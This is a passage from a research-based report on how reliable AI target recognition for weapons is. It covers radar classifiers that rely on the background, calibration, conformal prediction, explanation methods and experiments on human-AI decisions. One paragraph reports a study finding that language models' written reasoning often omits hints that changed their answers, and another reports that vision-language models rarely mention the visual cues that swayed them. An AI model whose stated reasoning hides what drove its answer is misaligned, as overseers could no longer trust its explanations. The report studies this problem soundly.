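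In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) tested a modern network on both datasets. It was right 99.1% of the time on MSTAR. For the newer dataset, it was trained on images from sandstone and bare soil. It was right on 96.8% of further images from those surroundings but only 22.8% of images from factory, urban and woodland scenes, partly because it had learned to use the background. Guessing would give 2.5%. A network first trained on about 180,000 radar images did no better, at 16.8%. The study is a single-author preprint, but the 22.8% is within the range of 12.9% to 33.6% that Liu and colleagues found for comparable networks.

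Viewing angle mattered almost as much. When Shaya trained networks on images from one angle, they were right on 83% to 89% of new images from that angle. Across all the combinations of training angles he tried, accuracy averaged 57% when the nearest training angle was 15° away, 39% at 30° and 26% at 45°. When an aircraft approaches a vehicle at constant height, its viewing angle steepens, and it can change by this much in a single approach. Adding training angles without increasing the total number of images did not help.

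Uneven training data caused a further problem. When the network was trained on images of every vehicle type at 15° only, its accuracy at 60° was 22.4%. Shaya then added 60° images for most vehicle types. Accuracy for the few types without them fell to 9.0%, and the network labelled most images of those vehicles as types that had 60° training images. Similarly, if an army has thorough images of enemy tanks from above but few of local lorries, improving its tank data could lead the network to label more lorries as tanks.

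Shaya measured accuracy, not confidence scores. The network's mean score would have had to fall from about 0.97 to about 0.23 for the network to stay calibrated in the new surroundings. The studies of photographs give little reason to expect such a large drop, but they do not rule it out for radar.

Other studies address vehicles that are missing from the training data altogether. In *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition*, a study from Johns Hopkins University and the US Army Research Laboratory, Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022) describe existing target-recognition software as not robust to unknown categories. They added a component meant to recognise objects outside the trained categories, which outperformed many alternatives on a military dataset and on CIFAR-10. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) argues that earlier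 methods for radar images, several of them tested on MSTAR, generalise weakly because they ignore how targets scatter radar waves. This criticism helps promote the paper's own competing method, but Shaya's results also give reason to expect weak generalisation.

### Ensembles, warnings and abstention

Ensembles, which average the scores of several separately trained networks, did best in most of Ovadia and colleagues' tests. They work because the networks tend to agree on familiar images and differ on unfamiliar ones. If three networks give an object scores of 0.96, 0.40 and 0.35 for being a tank, the average is 0.57, and a weapon with a threshold of 0.9 would not fire. Averaging doesn't help when the networks make the same mistake, which can happen when they are trained on the same images. If every tank in those images stood on grass, for instance, all the networks might treat grass as a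 sign of a tank.

Each added network needs more computation, which matters on a small munition with limited power, but five networks gave most of the benefit of larger ensembles. Roschewitz and colleagues found that developers who expect the data to shift should apply temperature scaling to each network before averaging the outputs, although scaling the average gave better calibration on familiar data.

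Another approach is to use a detector that measures how far an image departs from the training data and raises a warning above some limit. This relies on unfamiliar objects differing from the training data in whatever the detector measures. Developers also have to choose the limit using unfamiliar examples they can think of, which may not include the dangerous ones. They can easily collect images of house numbers or noise, but would struggle to collect images of every vehicle that civilians might drive through a war zone.

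A warning is useful only if it leads to a response, such as abstention. For example, *Explainable, Physics Aware, Trustworthy AI Paradigm Shift for Synthetic Aperture Radar* (2023) uses dropout to estimate uncertainty when detecting ships in radar images, and discards detections with very high uncertainty and very low scores.

Abstention relies on mistakes getting lower scores than correct labels. In one of Ovadia and colleagues' tests, networks learned to tell ten kinds of bacteria apart by their DNA and were then given a mixture that included 60 other kinds. Even with the best method, fewer than 65% of the labels with scores of 0.9 or above were correct.

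Hein and colleagues' figures allow a similar calculation for images. If 100 of 1,000 objects are outside the list, a threshold that passes 95% of the familiar objects and 78% of the unfamiliar ones lets through 855 familiar and 78 unfamiliar objects. The share of unfamiliar objects falls only from 10% to about 8%.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate. Shafer and Vovk (2007), in *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, present it as an addition to any prediction method. With 99 calibration cases and an error target of 10%, a common version works like this:

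1. Run the classifier on 99 images with known contents that played no part in its training.
2. Compute a nonconformity value for each image, which measures how badly the correct label fits. Here it is 1 minus the score of the correct category, so a tank with a tank score of 0.91 gets 0.09.
3. Sort the 99 values and take the 90th smallest, because (99 + 1) × 0.90 = 90. Suppose it is 0.70.
4. For a new image, put every category with a nonconformity value of at most 0.70 into the set. In other words, include every category that scores at least 0.30.

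Scores of 0.91 for tank, 0.07 for truck and 0.02 for bus produce the set {tank}. Scores of 0.55, 0.38 and 0.07 for the same three classes produce {tank, truck}. A designer could let a weapon attack only when the set is {tank}.

For an error target $\alpha$ and $n$ calibration cases, the rank in step 3 is $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up. The guarantee is

$$P(\text{correct label is in the set}) \geq 1 - \alpha$$

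The new image also has a nonconformity value for its correct label, which makes 100 values. If the new image comes from the same source as the other 99, its value is equally likely to hold any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This holds even if the scores are uncalibrated and the classifier is poor, though a poor classifier produces larger sets.

The 90% rate is an average over many possible calibration sets. For nine out of ten sets of 99 images, the true rate will lie between about 85% and 95%. Stricter targets need more data. An error target of 0.1%, for example, requires at least 999 calibration cases.

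This reasoning fails under shift because the new value is no longer equally likely to hold every rank. Suppose that in dust the correct category scores below 0.30 for 35 of every 100 vehicles. The sets then contain the correct category 65% of the time, while the display still shows 90%. *ConRad* (2026), which applies conformal prediction to medical images, warns that even a change of scanner may require new calibration. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) mentions versions designed to handle shift, but any such version must assume something about the kind or size of the shift. If the vehicle's category isn't on the list, no set can contain it.

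The guarantee also covers all categories together, not each one separately. Suppose the sets contain the correct label for 78 of 80 tanks and 12 of 20 trucks. That is 90 out of 100, which meets the 90% guarantee. But the sets for the other 8 trucks omit "truck", and the weapon attacks any of them whose set is {tank}. Developers can get a guarantee for trucks by calibrating on trucks alone, if they have enough truck images from the right place.

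*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) explains that the 90% describes how often the procedure succeeds, so it does not apply to any one answer. It also warns that a version adapted to return one label can attach very high confidence to an unfamiliar input, because confidence is high whenever all the other labels fit badly, even if the returned label does too. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) is more hopeful, saying that unfamiliar inputs lead to larger sets of labels. With nonconformity values based on softmax scores, that happens only if the scores for such inputs are spread out. If a system had no label for lorries and gave one a tank score of 0.97, it would produce the set {tank}.

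### Where scores can be trusted

Scores are most reliable when the software looks for a few distinctive types of target in surroundings it has already worked in, and when its users have recent test data from the same place and the same sensor. A camera watching one approach road to a base can meet these conditions because its angle stays fixed, most of the traffic is familiar, and guards can check what each vehicle was.

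This takes a manageable amount of data. If 300 recent detections above the threshold include no mistakes, the users can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. The detections must come from separate encounters, though, since 300 video frames of one truck count as only one.

A loitering munition over a town behind enemy lines is at the other extreme. Its users have few labelled images from the town and cannot inspect the vehicles up close, and the enemy has good reason to change how its vehicles look. A low score is still a good reason to abstain, but a high score is only weak evidence that the target has been identified correctly, because unfamiliar objects can get high scores too.

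Hughes reaches a similar conclusion on legal grounds. He thinks deep learning could recognise targets lawfully in "very narrow circumstances", but he opposes using it to do so in fully autonomous weapons unless developers can make it explainable and able to take account of context.

Even good local data go out of date. A test on the approach road in July is poor evidence of how reliable the scores will be on the same road under snow in December, or once the enemy starts putting out decoys.

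## Can a classifier explain why it chose a target?

A classifier that identifies tanks well in summer may recognise the tanks themselves or only the grass around them. Its confidence scores could be equally high in both cases. An explanation should show which one it relies on before the classifier is used in snow. Whether it does depends on the explanation's faithfulness, the degree to which it reflects what produced the label. A heat map centred on the tank would look convincing even if the network had relied on the grass.

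DARPA, the US military's research agency, set up its Explainable AI programme to make AI software easier to understand while keeping its performance high. *User-intuitive Explanations for Increasing the Transparency of Autonomous Agents*, by Stramandinoli, Israelsen and colleagues at the defence contractor Raytheon, describes three approaches. Developers could train a neural network to learn features that make its inner workings easier to follow, build a model that experts can understand directly, or experiment on a finished model to derive a simpler approximation of it.

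The methods are easier to compare on a single image, such as a radar image of a BTR-70 (an eight-wheeled armoured personnel carrier) standing on grass. The BTR-70 is one of the ten vehicles in MSTAR, the radar dataset from the 1990s. The image has three regions: the vehicle, its shadow (the dark area behind it that the radar beam doesn't reach) and the ground around it. The classifier has labelled the image "BTR-70".

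### Heat maps from gradients

The simplest heat map shows how sensitive the result is to each pixel. The software computes the gradient

$$g_i = \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial x_i}$$

where $x_i$ is the brightness of pixel $i$ and $z_k$ is the logit for category $k$. A large value means that a slight change in the pixel would change the logit a lot. It doesn't show what would happen if the pixel changed a lot, or if the whole vehicle vanished.

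Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works with larger areas. The last convolutional layer of a network contains many grids of numbers, each recording how strongly some learned pattern appears in each part of the image. Grad-CAM gives every grid a weight, adds up the weighted grids and sets negative totals to zero:

$$H_i = \max\Big(0, \sum_j w_j A_{ij}\Big), \qquad w_j = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{\partial z_k}{\partial A_{ij}}$$

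Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of pattern $j$ at position $i$, and $n$ is the number of positions. Suppose one grid responds to sharp corners, with a value of 5 on the BTR-70's hull and 0 on the ground, and another responds to grassy texture, with 0 on the hull and 4 on the ground. If their weights are 0.2 and 0.5, the hull gets a value of 1 and the ground gets 2, so the map is brighter on the grass than on the vehicle.

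### Hiding parts of the image

LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs no access to the inside of the network. It divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels, covers random patches with a uniform colour and records the classifier's score each time. It then fits a simple equation to the results:

$$\text{score} \approx b_0 + b_1 m_1 + b_2 m_2 + \dots + b_p m_p$$

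where $m_i$ is 1 if patch $i$ is visible and 0 if it is hidden. If $b_i$ is 0.05 for a patch of hull and 0.20 for a patch of grass, the grass raised the score four times as much. Stramandinoli and colleagues see an advantage in methods of this kind for target recognition, because the algorithms change constantly and a supplier may keep them secret.

SHAP, another method that hides parts of the input, borrows the Shapley value from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among the players. In this case the players are parts of the image and the winnings are the classifier's output. The software reveals the parts one at a time, notes how much each adds, and averages over every possible order. As a formula,

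$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the set of all $n$ parts and $v(S)$ is the output when only the parts in $S$ are visible.

Belloni, Aouf and colleagues, in *Explainability of Deep SAR ATR Through Feature Analysis*, measured everything this formula needs except the result for a fully black image. They blacked out regions of MSTAR test images and counted how often a network still chose the right label. For the BTR-70 it was right on 100% of whole images, 70% with only the ground visible, 6% with only the vehicle and 2% with only the shadow. The vehicle and the ground together gave 98%, the shadow and the ground 29%, and the vehicle and the shadow 5%. If the network never labels a fully black image "BTR-70", the six orders give these contributions in percentage points:

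| Order of revealing | Vehicle adds | Shadow adds | Ground adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, shadow, ground | 6 | −1 | 95 |
| Vehicle, ground, shadow | 6 | 2 | 92 |
| Shadow, vehicle, ground | 3 | 2 | 95 |
| Shadow, ground, vehicle | 71 | 2 | 27 |
| Ground, vehicle, shadow | 28 | 2 | 70 |
| Ground, shadow, vehicle | 71 | −41 | 70 |
| **Average** | **31** | **−6** | **75** |

By this measure, the ground contributed more than twice as much as the vehicle. The figures cover all test images of the BTR-70, but the same calculation works for the score of a single image.

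Three regions have eight combinations, while 100 patches have about $10^{30}$. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) notes that software therefore estimates Shapley values from a sample of combinations. It also warns that the choice of $v$ strongly affects the results. For example, "removing" the grass by painting it black can give a different answer from replacing it with noise. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) points out that the Shapley value is the only way to divide the total that satisfies four fairness conditions, and that class activation maps, the family that includes Grad-CAM, have no comparable theoretical basis.

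### Concepts, prototypes, counterfactuals and stand-ins

Analysts think in terms of turrets and wheels, and Stramandinoli and colleagues argue that experts without AI training prefer explanations in such terms to highlighted pixels. A method called TCAV tests how much a named concept affects a network's output. A person collects images with and without a concept such as visible wheels, and the software finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two groups. It then checks how often a small step in that direction raises the BTR-70 logit. TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of, so it won't reveal that the network relies on damp grass if nobody collects examples of it. A later method, ACE, looks for concepts automatically by grouping image patches that the network represents in similar ways.

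*This Looks Like That* (2019), from the research group of the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, describes a prototype network, which classifies an image by comparing parts of it with patches stored from training images. The network multiplies each similarity score by a weight and adds the results to get each category's logit. If the BTR-70 image scores 3 for similarity to a stored patch of hull and 4 for similarity to a stored patch of grass, both with a weight of 1, the logit is 7 and more than half of it came from the grass.

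A counterfactual explanation is a changed version of the image that gets a different label. For the BTR-70, the software might find that replacing only the grass with sand changes the label to "BTR-60". Many other changes could have the same effect, and the software usually shows only a few. Some methods use an image generator to make the changes, so the generator also limits which changes they can find.

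Developers can also train a simpler model to imitate the classifier and explain that model instead. LIME's equation imitates the classifier for one image only. Stramandinoli and colleagues trained a second model on the inputs and outputs of a closed one, so that they could apply methods that need access to a network's internals. This helps a buyer whose supplier won't reveal the software, but a heat map from the second model explains only that model, and the two could give the BTR-70 the same label for different reasons.

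### Tests of faithfulness

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposed a way to test explanations without knowing the right one. The test replaces a trained image classifier's weights with random numbers, layer by layer, which destroys what the classifier learned. A faithful heat map should then change completely. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM did change, but those from guided backpropagation, which produces crisp outlines of objects, barely changed when the upper layers became random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that traces outlines without distinguishing categories of object. Such a map would show a sharp BTR-70 even if the network could not recognise one.

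Passing the test only shows that a map depends on the network in some way. In *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations help people find a fault they don't already suspect. They planted misleading cues in training images, so they knew which networks relied on the cues, then applied heat maps, concept tests and a method that lists the most influential training images. None of these methods was effective when the user didn't know what the cue was, especially if the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Heat maps also raised false alarms by pointing to cues the network did not use.

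Part of the problem is mathematical. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for models as flexible as neural networks, some attribution methods, including SHAP, can be no better than random guessing at inferring how the output would respond to a change in the input. The proof covers methods whose attributions are "complete", meaning that they add up to the difference between the actual output and a baseline, and "linear", meaning that the attributions for a sum of two models are the sums of their attributions.

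Suppose two classifiers use only the brightness of the hull, which is 0 in the baseline and 1 in the image. Both give a score of 0.2 at brightness 0 and 0.9 at brightness 1. The first classifier's score rises steadily, while the second's climbs to 0.98 at brightness 0.8 and then falls. Any attribution method that satisfies completeness gives brightness an attribution of 0.7 in both cases, even though a slightly brighter hull would raise the first score and lower the second. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend starting from a specific question and running the model repeatedly to answer it. For example, to find out whether wet ground changes the label, a tester should make the ground wet and run the classifier.

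### Written reasons

A vision-language model, which takes images and produces text, can answer "why?" with a phrase such as "eight wheels and a sloping nose". *Towards a Large Language-Vision Question Answering Model for MSTAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2026) applies such a model to the MSTAR images, describes this as apparently the first attempt to do so, and proposes an assistant that would detect and compare objects for radar analysts. A written reason is easier for an analyst to follow than a heat map, but it may have little to do with how the software arrived at the label.

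*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025), a study from the AI company Anthropic, tested whether language models' written reasoning reveals what influenced their answers. The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain answer. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so the rates may not hold for newer ones.

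Accurate explanations seem harder to get for images than for text. *A Closer Look at Bias and Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Large (Vision) Language Models* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2025) found that vision-language models rarely mentioned subtle visual cues that had swayed their answers, and mentioned cues in the text more often. A model that had relied on a visual cue such as the grass behind a vehicle could still write about wheels, because descriptions of armoured vehicles in its training data mention wheels.

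### Radar classifiers that relied on the ground

The strongest evidence that explanation methods can find a real fault in target recognition comes from MSTAR. Across all ten vehicles, Belloni and colleagues' network correctly identified 98% of whole images. Accuracy fell to 27% when they blacked out the vehicle, and to 33% when they blacked out the ground but left the vehicle and its shadow. The pattern varied by vehicle, and the network recognised 99% of images of a ZSU anti-aircraft gun from the vehicle alone.

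The network labelled 97% of images of a ZIL truck correctly when only the ground was visible. It may have learned to recognise the ground around that truck, but Belloni and colleagues suggest that "ZIL" may also be its default label when uncertain. They add that some echoes that appear outside the vehicle's outline may have bounced off the vehicle first, in which case the ground carries legitimate information about it.

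In *Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2023) computed Shapley values for the same three regions in eight networks, all with test accuracies between 93% and 98%. The ground's share of the total ranged from 27% to 50%. It was highest in the most accurate network, where the vehicle's share was only 27%. They then randomly varied the brightness of the ground relative to the vehicle, so that brightness no longer indicated the category. The ground's share fell, which confirmed that brightness was one of the cues, but large networks still detected the ground's texture.

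*Feature Relevance Evaluation using Grad-CAM, LIME and SHAP* (2022) reaches the opposite conclusion, reporting that a network trained on MSTAR used only the vehicle and not the ground. An earlier Grad-CAM study by Heiligers and Huizing, which Shaya cites, found that its network relied on the ground for six of the ten vehicles. Both results could be right, because the networks differed. But someone who looked only at the heat maps of an untested network would not know which result to expect.

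Experiments on the images themselves give firmer evidence. Blacking out parts of test images can mislead, because a network trained without black patches may perform badly just because they are unfamiliar. Shaya avoided this by training separate networks on masked images. With the middle of each MSTAR image blacked out, leaving only a frame of ground 16 pixels wide, the network was still right 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. On the newer radar dataset with 40 vehicle types, a network given only the background reached 63.3%, compared with 2.5% for guessing.

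These results prove that the ground reveals the category, but not that a network given the whole image uses it. Shaya's test in new surroundings provided better evidence that networks do. Networks given whole images were 22.8% accurate, while those given only the vehicle and a little ground around it were 30.8% accurate, so the networks given more of the image must have relied on the surroundings. Even without most of the background, more than two-thirds of the labels were wrong, so the background explains only part of the failure.

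Shaya also compared a network first trained on ordinary photographs with one first trained on radar images. Both did equally well on whole MSTAR images, but with the vehicle removed, the photograph-trained network scored 73.3% and the radar-trained network 79.2%. The radar-trained network was therefore better at using the ground to classify the image, a difference that a buyer who looked only at the standard test result would not see.

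In this case, explanations and masking tests revealed a fault that developers could correct before anyone used the classifier in a weapon. But the researchers already had reason to suspect the ground in MSTAR images, which, according to Shaya, others had warned about as early as 2004. Adebayo and colleagues' tests with planted cues are a better guide to whether explanations can reveal a cue that nobody suspects, and the explanations did poorly in those tests. All of this work took place in laboratories, with known vehicles, and none of it examined an attack.

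### Should a weapon's classifier have to be explainable?

Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, made the legal case for explanations while DARPA was still assessing the first phase of its explainable AI programme. She argued that explanations would show testers which signals a weapon used and the limits of its ability, and might help a supervisor notice an early misstep. She accepted that they would not make the weapon better at telling civilians from combatants. Responsibility for a failure would also be easier to assign, because it would fall on whoever had reviewed the explanations and approved the weapon. In her view, developers could also program a weapon to attack only if its explanation met certain criteria.

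Salmanowitz noted that all this depended on the success of DARPA's programme and similar projects. The last proposal also requires faithful explanations. If a weapon could attack only when its stated reason was "turret visible", it would pass this check whenever the software produced those words, even if something else had led to the label.

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019), Rudin rejects explanations added to opaque models. She argues that such an explanation cannot match the original model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the classifier 90% of the time is wrong about the other 10%, and its user doesn't know which cases those are. She adds that a heat map shows where a network found information but not how it used it, and can look much the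 same for a right label and a wrong one. She recommends models whose computation people can follow, and disputes the common belief that such models must be less accurate.

Her evidence on accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as criminal records, and weaker for images. Radar researchers are also working on interpretable models. *An Interpretable Two-Stage Feature Decomposition Method for Deep Learning-based SAR ATR* (2025) breaks a network's internal features down into scattering centres, the points on a vehicle that return strong echoes, and expresses the prediction as a weighted sum of these physical components. An analyst could check whether a component belongs to a known part of the vehicle. But an interpretable model can still choose a target for bad reasons. A prototype network can store patches of grass, and being able to see them helps only if somebody looks at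 them and removes them. A neural network also produces the similarity scores, and it may treat two patches as alike for reasons no analyst can see.

The philosopher Nathan Wood doubts that explanations matter much to the people who use weapons. In *Explainable AI in the Military Domain* (2024), he argues that they mainly serve designers and troubleshooters, and that they can lead users to expect too few mistakes. In *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026), he adds that people trust one another, and handlers trust their dogs, without seeing into their minds, so an opaque system can also earn trust by working as intended under many test conditions. A system that gives wrong explanations may lose more trust than one that gives none. Wood considers training and familiarity more important than explainable AI, though he doesn't oppose it.

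The radar studies support Wood's view of who benefits, since all of them needed time, marked regions and engineers. His comparison with dogs is less convincing for some weapons. A handler works with the same dog for years, but a loitering munition is destroyed in its first attack, and an update can change how the next one behaves. A good test record is also not enough if the surroundings then change.

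Advocates of explainable weapons reply that commanders cannot foresee a system's effects if they have no idea how it works. Wood has partly accepted this. In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) write that opacity can prevent users from knowing which mistakes might occur, and so from choosing limits that would guard against them. They argue that users need at least a minimal understanding of a system to limit where, when and against what types of target it is used, and that anyone without that understanding should not deploy it. They think explainability can help commanders choose those limits but cannot replace judgment.

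The two sides therefore disagree less about what commanders must know than about how they should learn it. A commander could decide whether to use the munition in a wood from a test report showing that the classifier relies partly on the ground and has failed in woodland, but not from a heat map of one BTR-70. The commander needs the test results, though engineers may need explanation methods to work out which tests to run.

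Some useful limits on a classifier don't depend on explaining its choices. Shaya proposes that software compare the angle of each new image with the closest angle among the reference images of each possible vehicle type, and refer the image to an analyst if the gap is large. The sensor already provides the angle, so this works even with an opaque network. If the weapon has no link to an analyst, it could abstain.

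## Do scores and explanations improve people's decisions?

Referring a doubtful image to an analyst helps only if the analyst decides better than the software would. Researchers have run hundreds of experiments on related questions with decision-support systems. Many participants were online workers who judged reviews, incomes or meals without a tight deadline. Military operators have more training for their task but often far less time.

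### What counts as an improvement

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish two standards. If $H$ is the performance of people alone, $A$ that of the software alone and $T$ that of both together, then

$$\text{augmentation: } T > H \qquad\qquad \text{synergy: } T > \max(H, A)$$

In one experiment, people did two tasks with the help of software that was 73% accurate at each. They sorted pictures of birds with 81% accuracy alone and 90% with the software. This is called synergy because the combination did better than either the people or the software alone. The software also raised their accuracy at spotting fake hotel reviews from 55% to 69%. This is called augmentation because people did better with the software than without it, although the software alone would have been more accurate still.

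Augmentation is a reasonable standard where law or policy requires a person to decide, because the software isn't allowed to act alone. But people also defend human approval of targets as a safeguard against the software's mistakes. To test that claim, researchers must study what people do when the software is wrong.

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong, so researchers have to measure the two separately. Suppose software labels 100 vehicles "military", of which 80 are military and 20 are civilian, and an analyst approves or rejects each label. The figures are invented:

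| Display | Right labels approved (of 80) | Wrong labels approved (of 20) | All approvals | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 68 | 8 | 76 | 80 |
| Label and a persuasive explanation | 74 | 14 | 88 | 80 |
| Label and a display that exposes errors | 74 | 4 | 78 | 90 |

The persuasive explanation increases the analyst's trust, measured by approvals, but leaves accuracy at 80%. The errors also become more serious, because the analyst approves attacks on 14 civilian vehicles instead of 8. The accuracy figure doesn't reflect this because it counts a missed tank and an approved attack on a civilian truck as equal errors. The third display raises accuracy by ten percentage points and barely changes total approvals. An evaluation based on trust alone would choose the persuasive explanation over this more accurate display.

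### Results across many experiments

Vaccaro and colleagues' 2024 meta-analysis pools the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. To compare results across different tasks, it uses Hedges' *g*, the difference between two average results divided by the spread among participants. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

People with software did better than people alone, with a *g* of 0.64. They did worse than the better of the two alone, and neither explanations nor confidence scores made a significant difference to that result:

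| Experiments | *g* against the better of person and software | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Without an explanation | −0.21 | −0.41 to −0.01 |
| With an explanation | −0.25 | −0.43 to −0.06 |
| Without a confidence score | −0.29 | −0.50 to −0.08 |
| With a confidence score | −0.12 | −0.31 to 0.07 |

The figures for confidence scores are consistent with a modest benefit, but they come from comparing different experiments, so other differences between the experiments could hide an effect or create one. Whether people or the software were better at the task mattered much more. Where people were better, the combination did better than either alone (*g* = 0.46), but where the software was better, the combination did worse than the software alone (*g* = −0.54).

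In an October 2026 update in *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 420 papers on generative AI, such as language models, and found the same pattern. People using AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (*g* = −0.35).

The gains from using software, compared with working alone, were larger in experiments that included explanations. This finding is exploratory and doesn't establish that the explanations caused the gains. A larger gain also wouldn't prove that people had become better at spotting errors, because if software is more accurate than its users, anything that makes them follow it more often will raise their accuracy.

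The update is also limited as evidence about weapons because it leaves out conventional image classifiers. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, with limited checks by the researchers. The 2024 analysis is older but covers systems more like the software used for target recognition.

### Confidence scores can guide trust without raising accuracy

In *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) asked 72 online workers to predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Nine people did each of the eight versions of the task. Participants practised on 20 cases and then judged 40 that were spread evenly across the software's confidence levels. They gave their own answer first and could then switch to the software's.

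The scores were well calibrated, and people used them sensibly. With the scores visible, participants switched more often when the software was over 80% confident. Without scores, they switched about equally often at every confidence level.

The participants' final accuracy did not change significantly. Working alone, they were right 65% of the time, compared with 75% for the software. They were less accurate than the software even where its confidence was lowest, so rejecting its doubtful answers did not help them. Where the software was confident, they already agreed with it in most cases, so they had few answers to switch. But with only nine people per version, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

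A second experiment replaced the score with bars showing how much each fact, such as age or occupation, contributed to the prediction. The bars did not significantly affect when people switched or how accurate people were. Only nine people took part, so this is weak evidence against explanations.

### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

*Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) reports a much larger test, with 1,626 online workers. The workers judged whether beer and book reviews were positive and answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which people and software were about equally accurate, so that each had a chance to correct the other.

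Some participants saw the software's answer with a calibrated confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, such as highlighting on the words that most influenced the answer. On beer reviews, people alone were 82% accurate and the software 84%. People who saw the answer and score reached 89%, and those who also saw highlighted words reached 88%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations brought no significant gain on the other tasks either. Bansal and colleagues also tried explanations written by a human expert, which did no better, so the quality of the software's explanations was probably not the main problem.

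On beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the software's answer made people more accurate when the answer was right and less accurate when it was wrong, which the average didn't show. On book reviews, however, explanations improved accuracy by 5% when the software was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the software's mistakes on these reviews were easy to notice, so participants learned to rely on it less.

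The researchers also tested an adaptive display, which added the evidence for the second most likely answer whenever the software's confidence was low. A targeting classifier with this display would show the evidence for "truck" next to the evidence for "tank". People followed the software less often in the uncertain cases, as intended, but people who doubt the software's answer still have to work out the right one, and overall accuracy did not improve significantly.

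Several experiments from 2026 also found that explanations affect how people feel more reliably than how well they decide:

- In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations raised participants' average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 but did not make them more accurate than the software's prediction alone had.
- *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) found that neutral explanations written by a language model made people follow predictions more often, with no significant effect on accuracy.
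- *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports that adding written explanations to visual ones increased how well 128 participants felt they understood the software and how much they trusted it. Neither rating measures whether they would reject a wrong answer.

Other explanations had no measurable effect even on trust. In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), participants agreed with the software's parole recommendations 57% of the time when given explanations about their fairness and 59% without, which is not a significant difference. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were more confident in their decisions when the software's certainty was higher, but explanations changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the software.

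*Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) tested counterfactual explanations, with more encouraging results. Giving people a range of values improved both their understanding of the model and the trust they showed in their behaviour. Giving them a single value, or a list of the most important factors, did not improve both. These ranges could help engineers and commanders learn a classifier's limits before a mission, even if they would be too much to read for each vehicle.

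### Making people think before they see the advice

People may accept wrong advice because they treat an explanation as a sign of competence without examining its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tried to interrupt this habit in an experiment with 199 online workers (*To Trust or to Think*, 2021). Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute. Simulated software recognised the right ingredient 75% of the time.

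Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see the advice. Buçinca and colleagues call these measures cognitive forcing. The results for the choice of ingredient were:

| | No software | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the software was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
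| Followed the software when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing people to think made them less likely to copy the software's mistakes, but it didn't significantly improve their overall accuracy. When the software was wrong, they still did much worse than people working without it. Adding a confidence score to the explanation when the software was uncertain made no significant difference.

The better a design protected people from wrong advice, the less they trusted and liked it. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy demanding mental work. An armed force could require its analysts to use an unpopular design, but it would have to check that they don't just click through it.

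The delay would be practical in some targeting work. At the reported rate for Maven of about 340 targets a day, a 30-second pause for each would add less than three hours of staff time a day. Pausing before every detection would take far more time, since most detections never lead to a strike.

### Showing several possible labels

Another option is to replace the single label with a set of possible labels, using conformal prediction. The set is larger when the prediction is less certain. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a randomised trial with three tasks: recognising objects photographed from awkward angles, identifying emotions in online comments, and classifying names in sentences.

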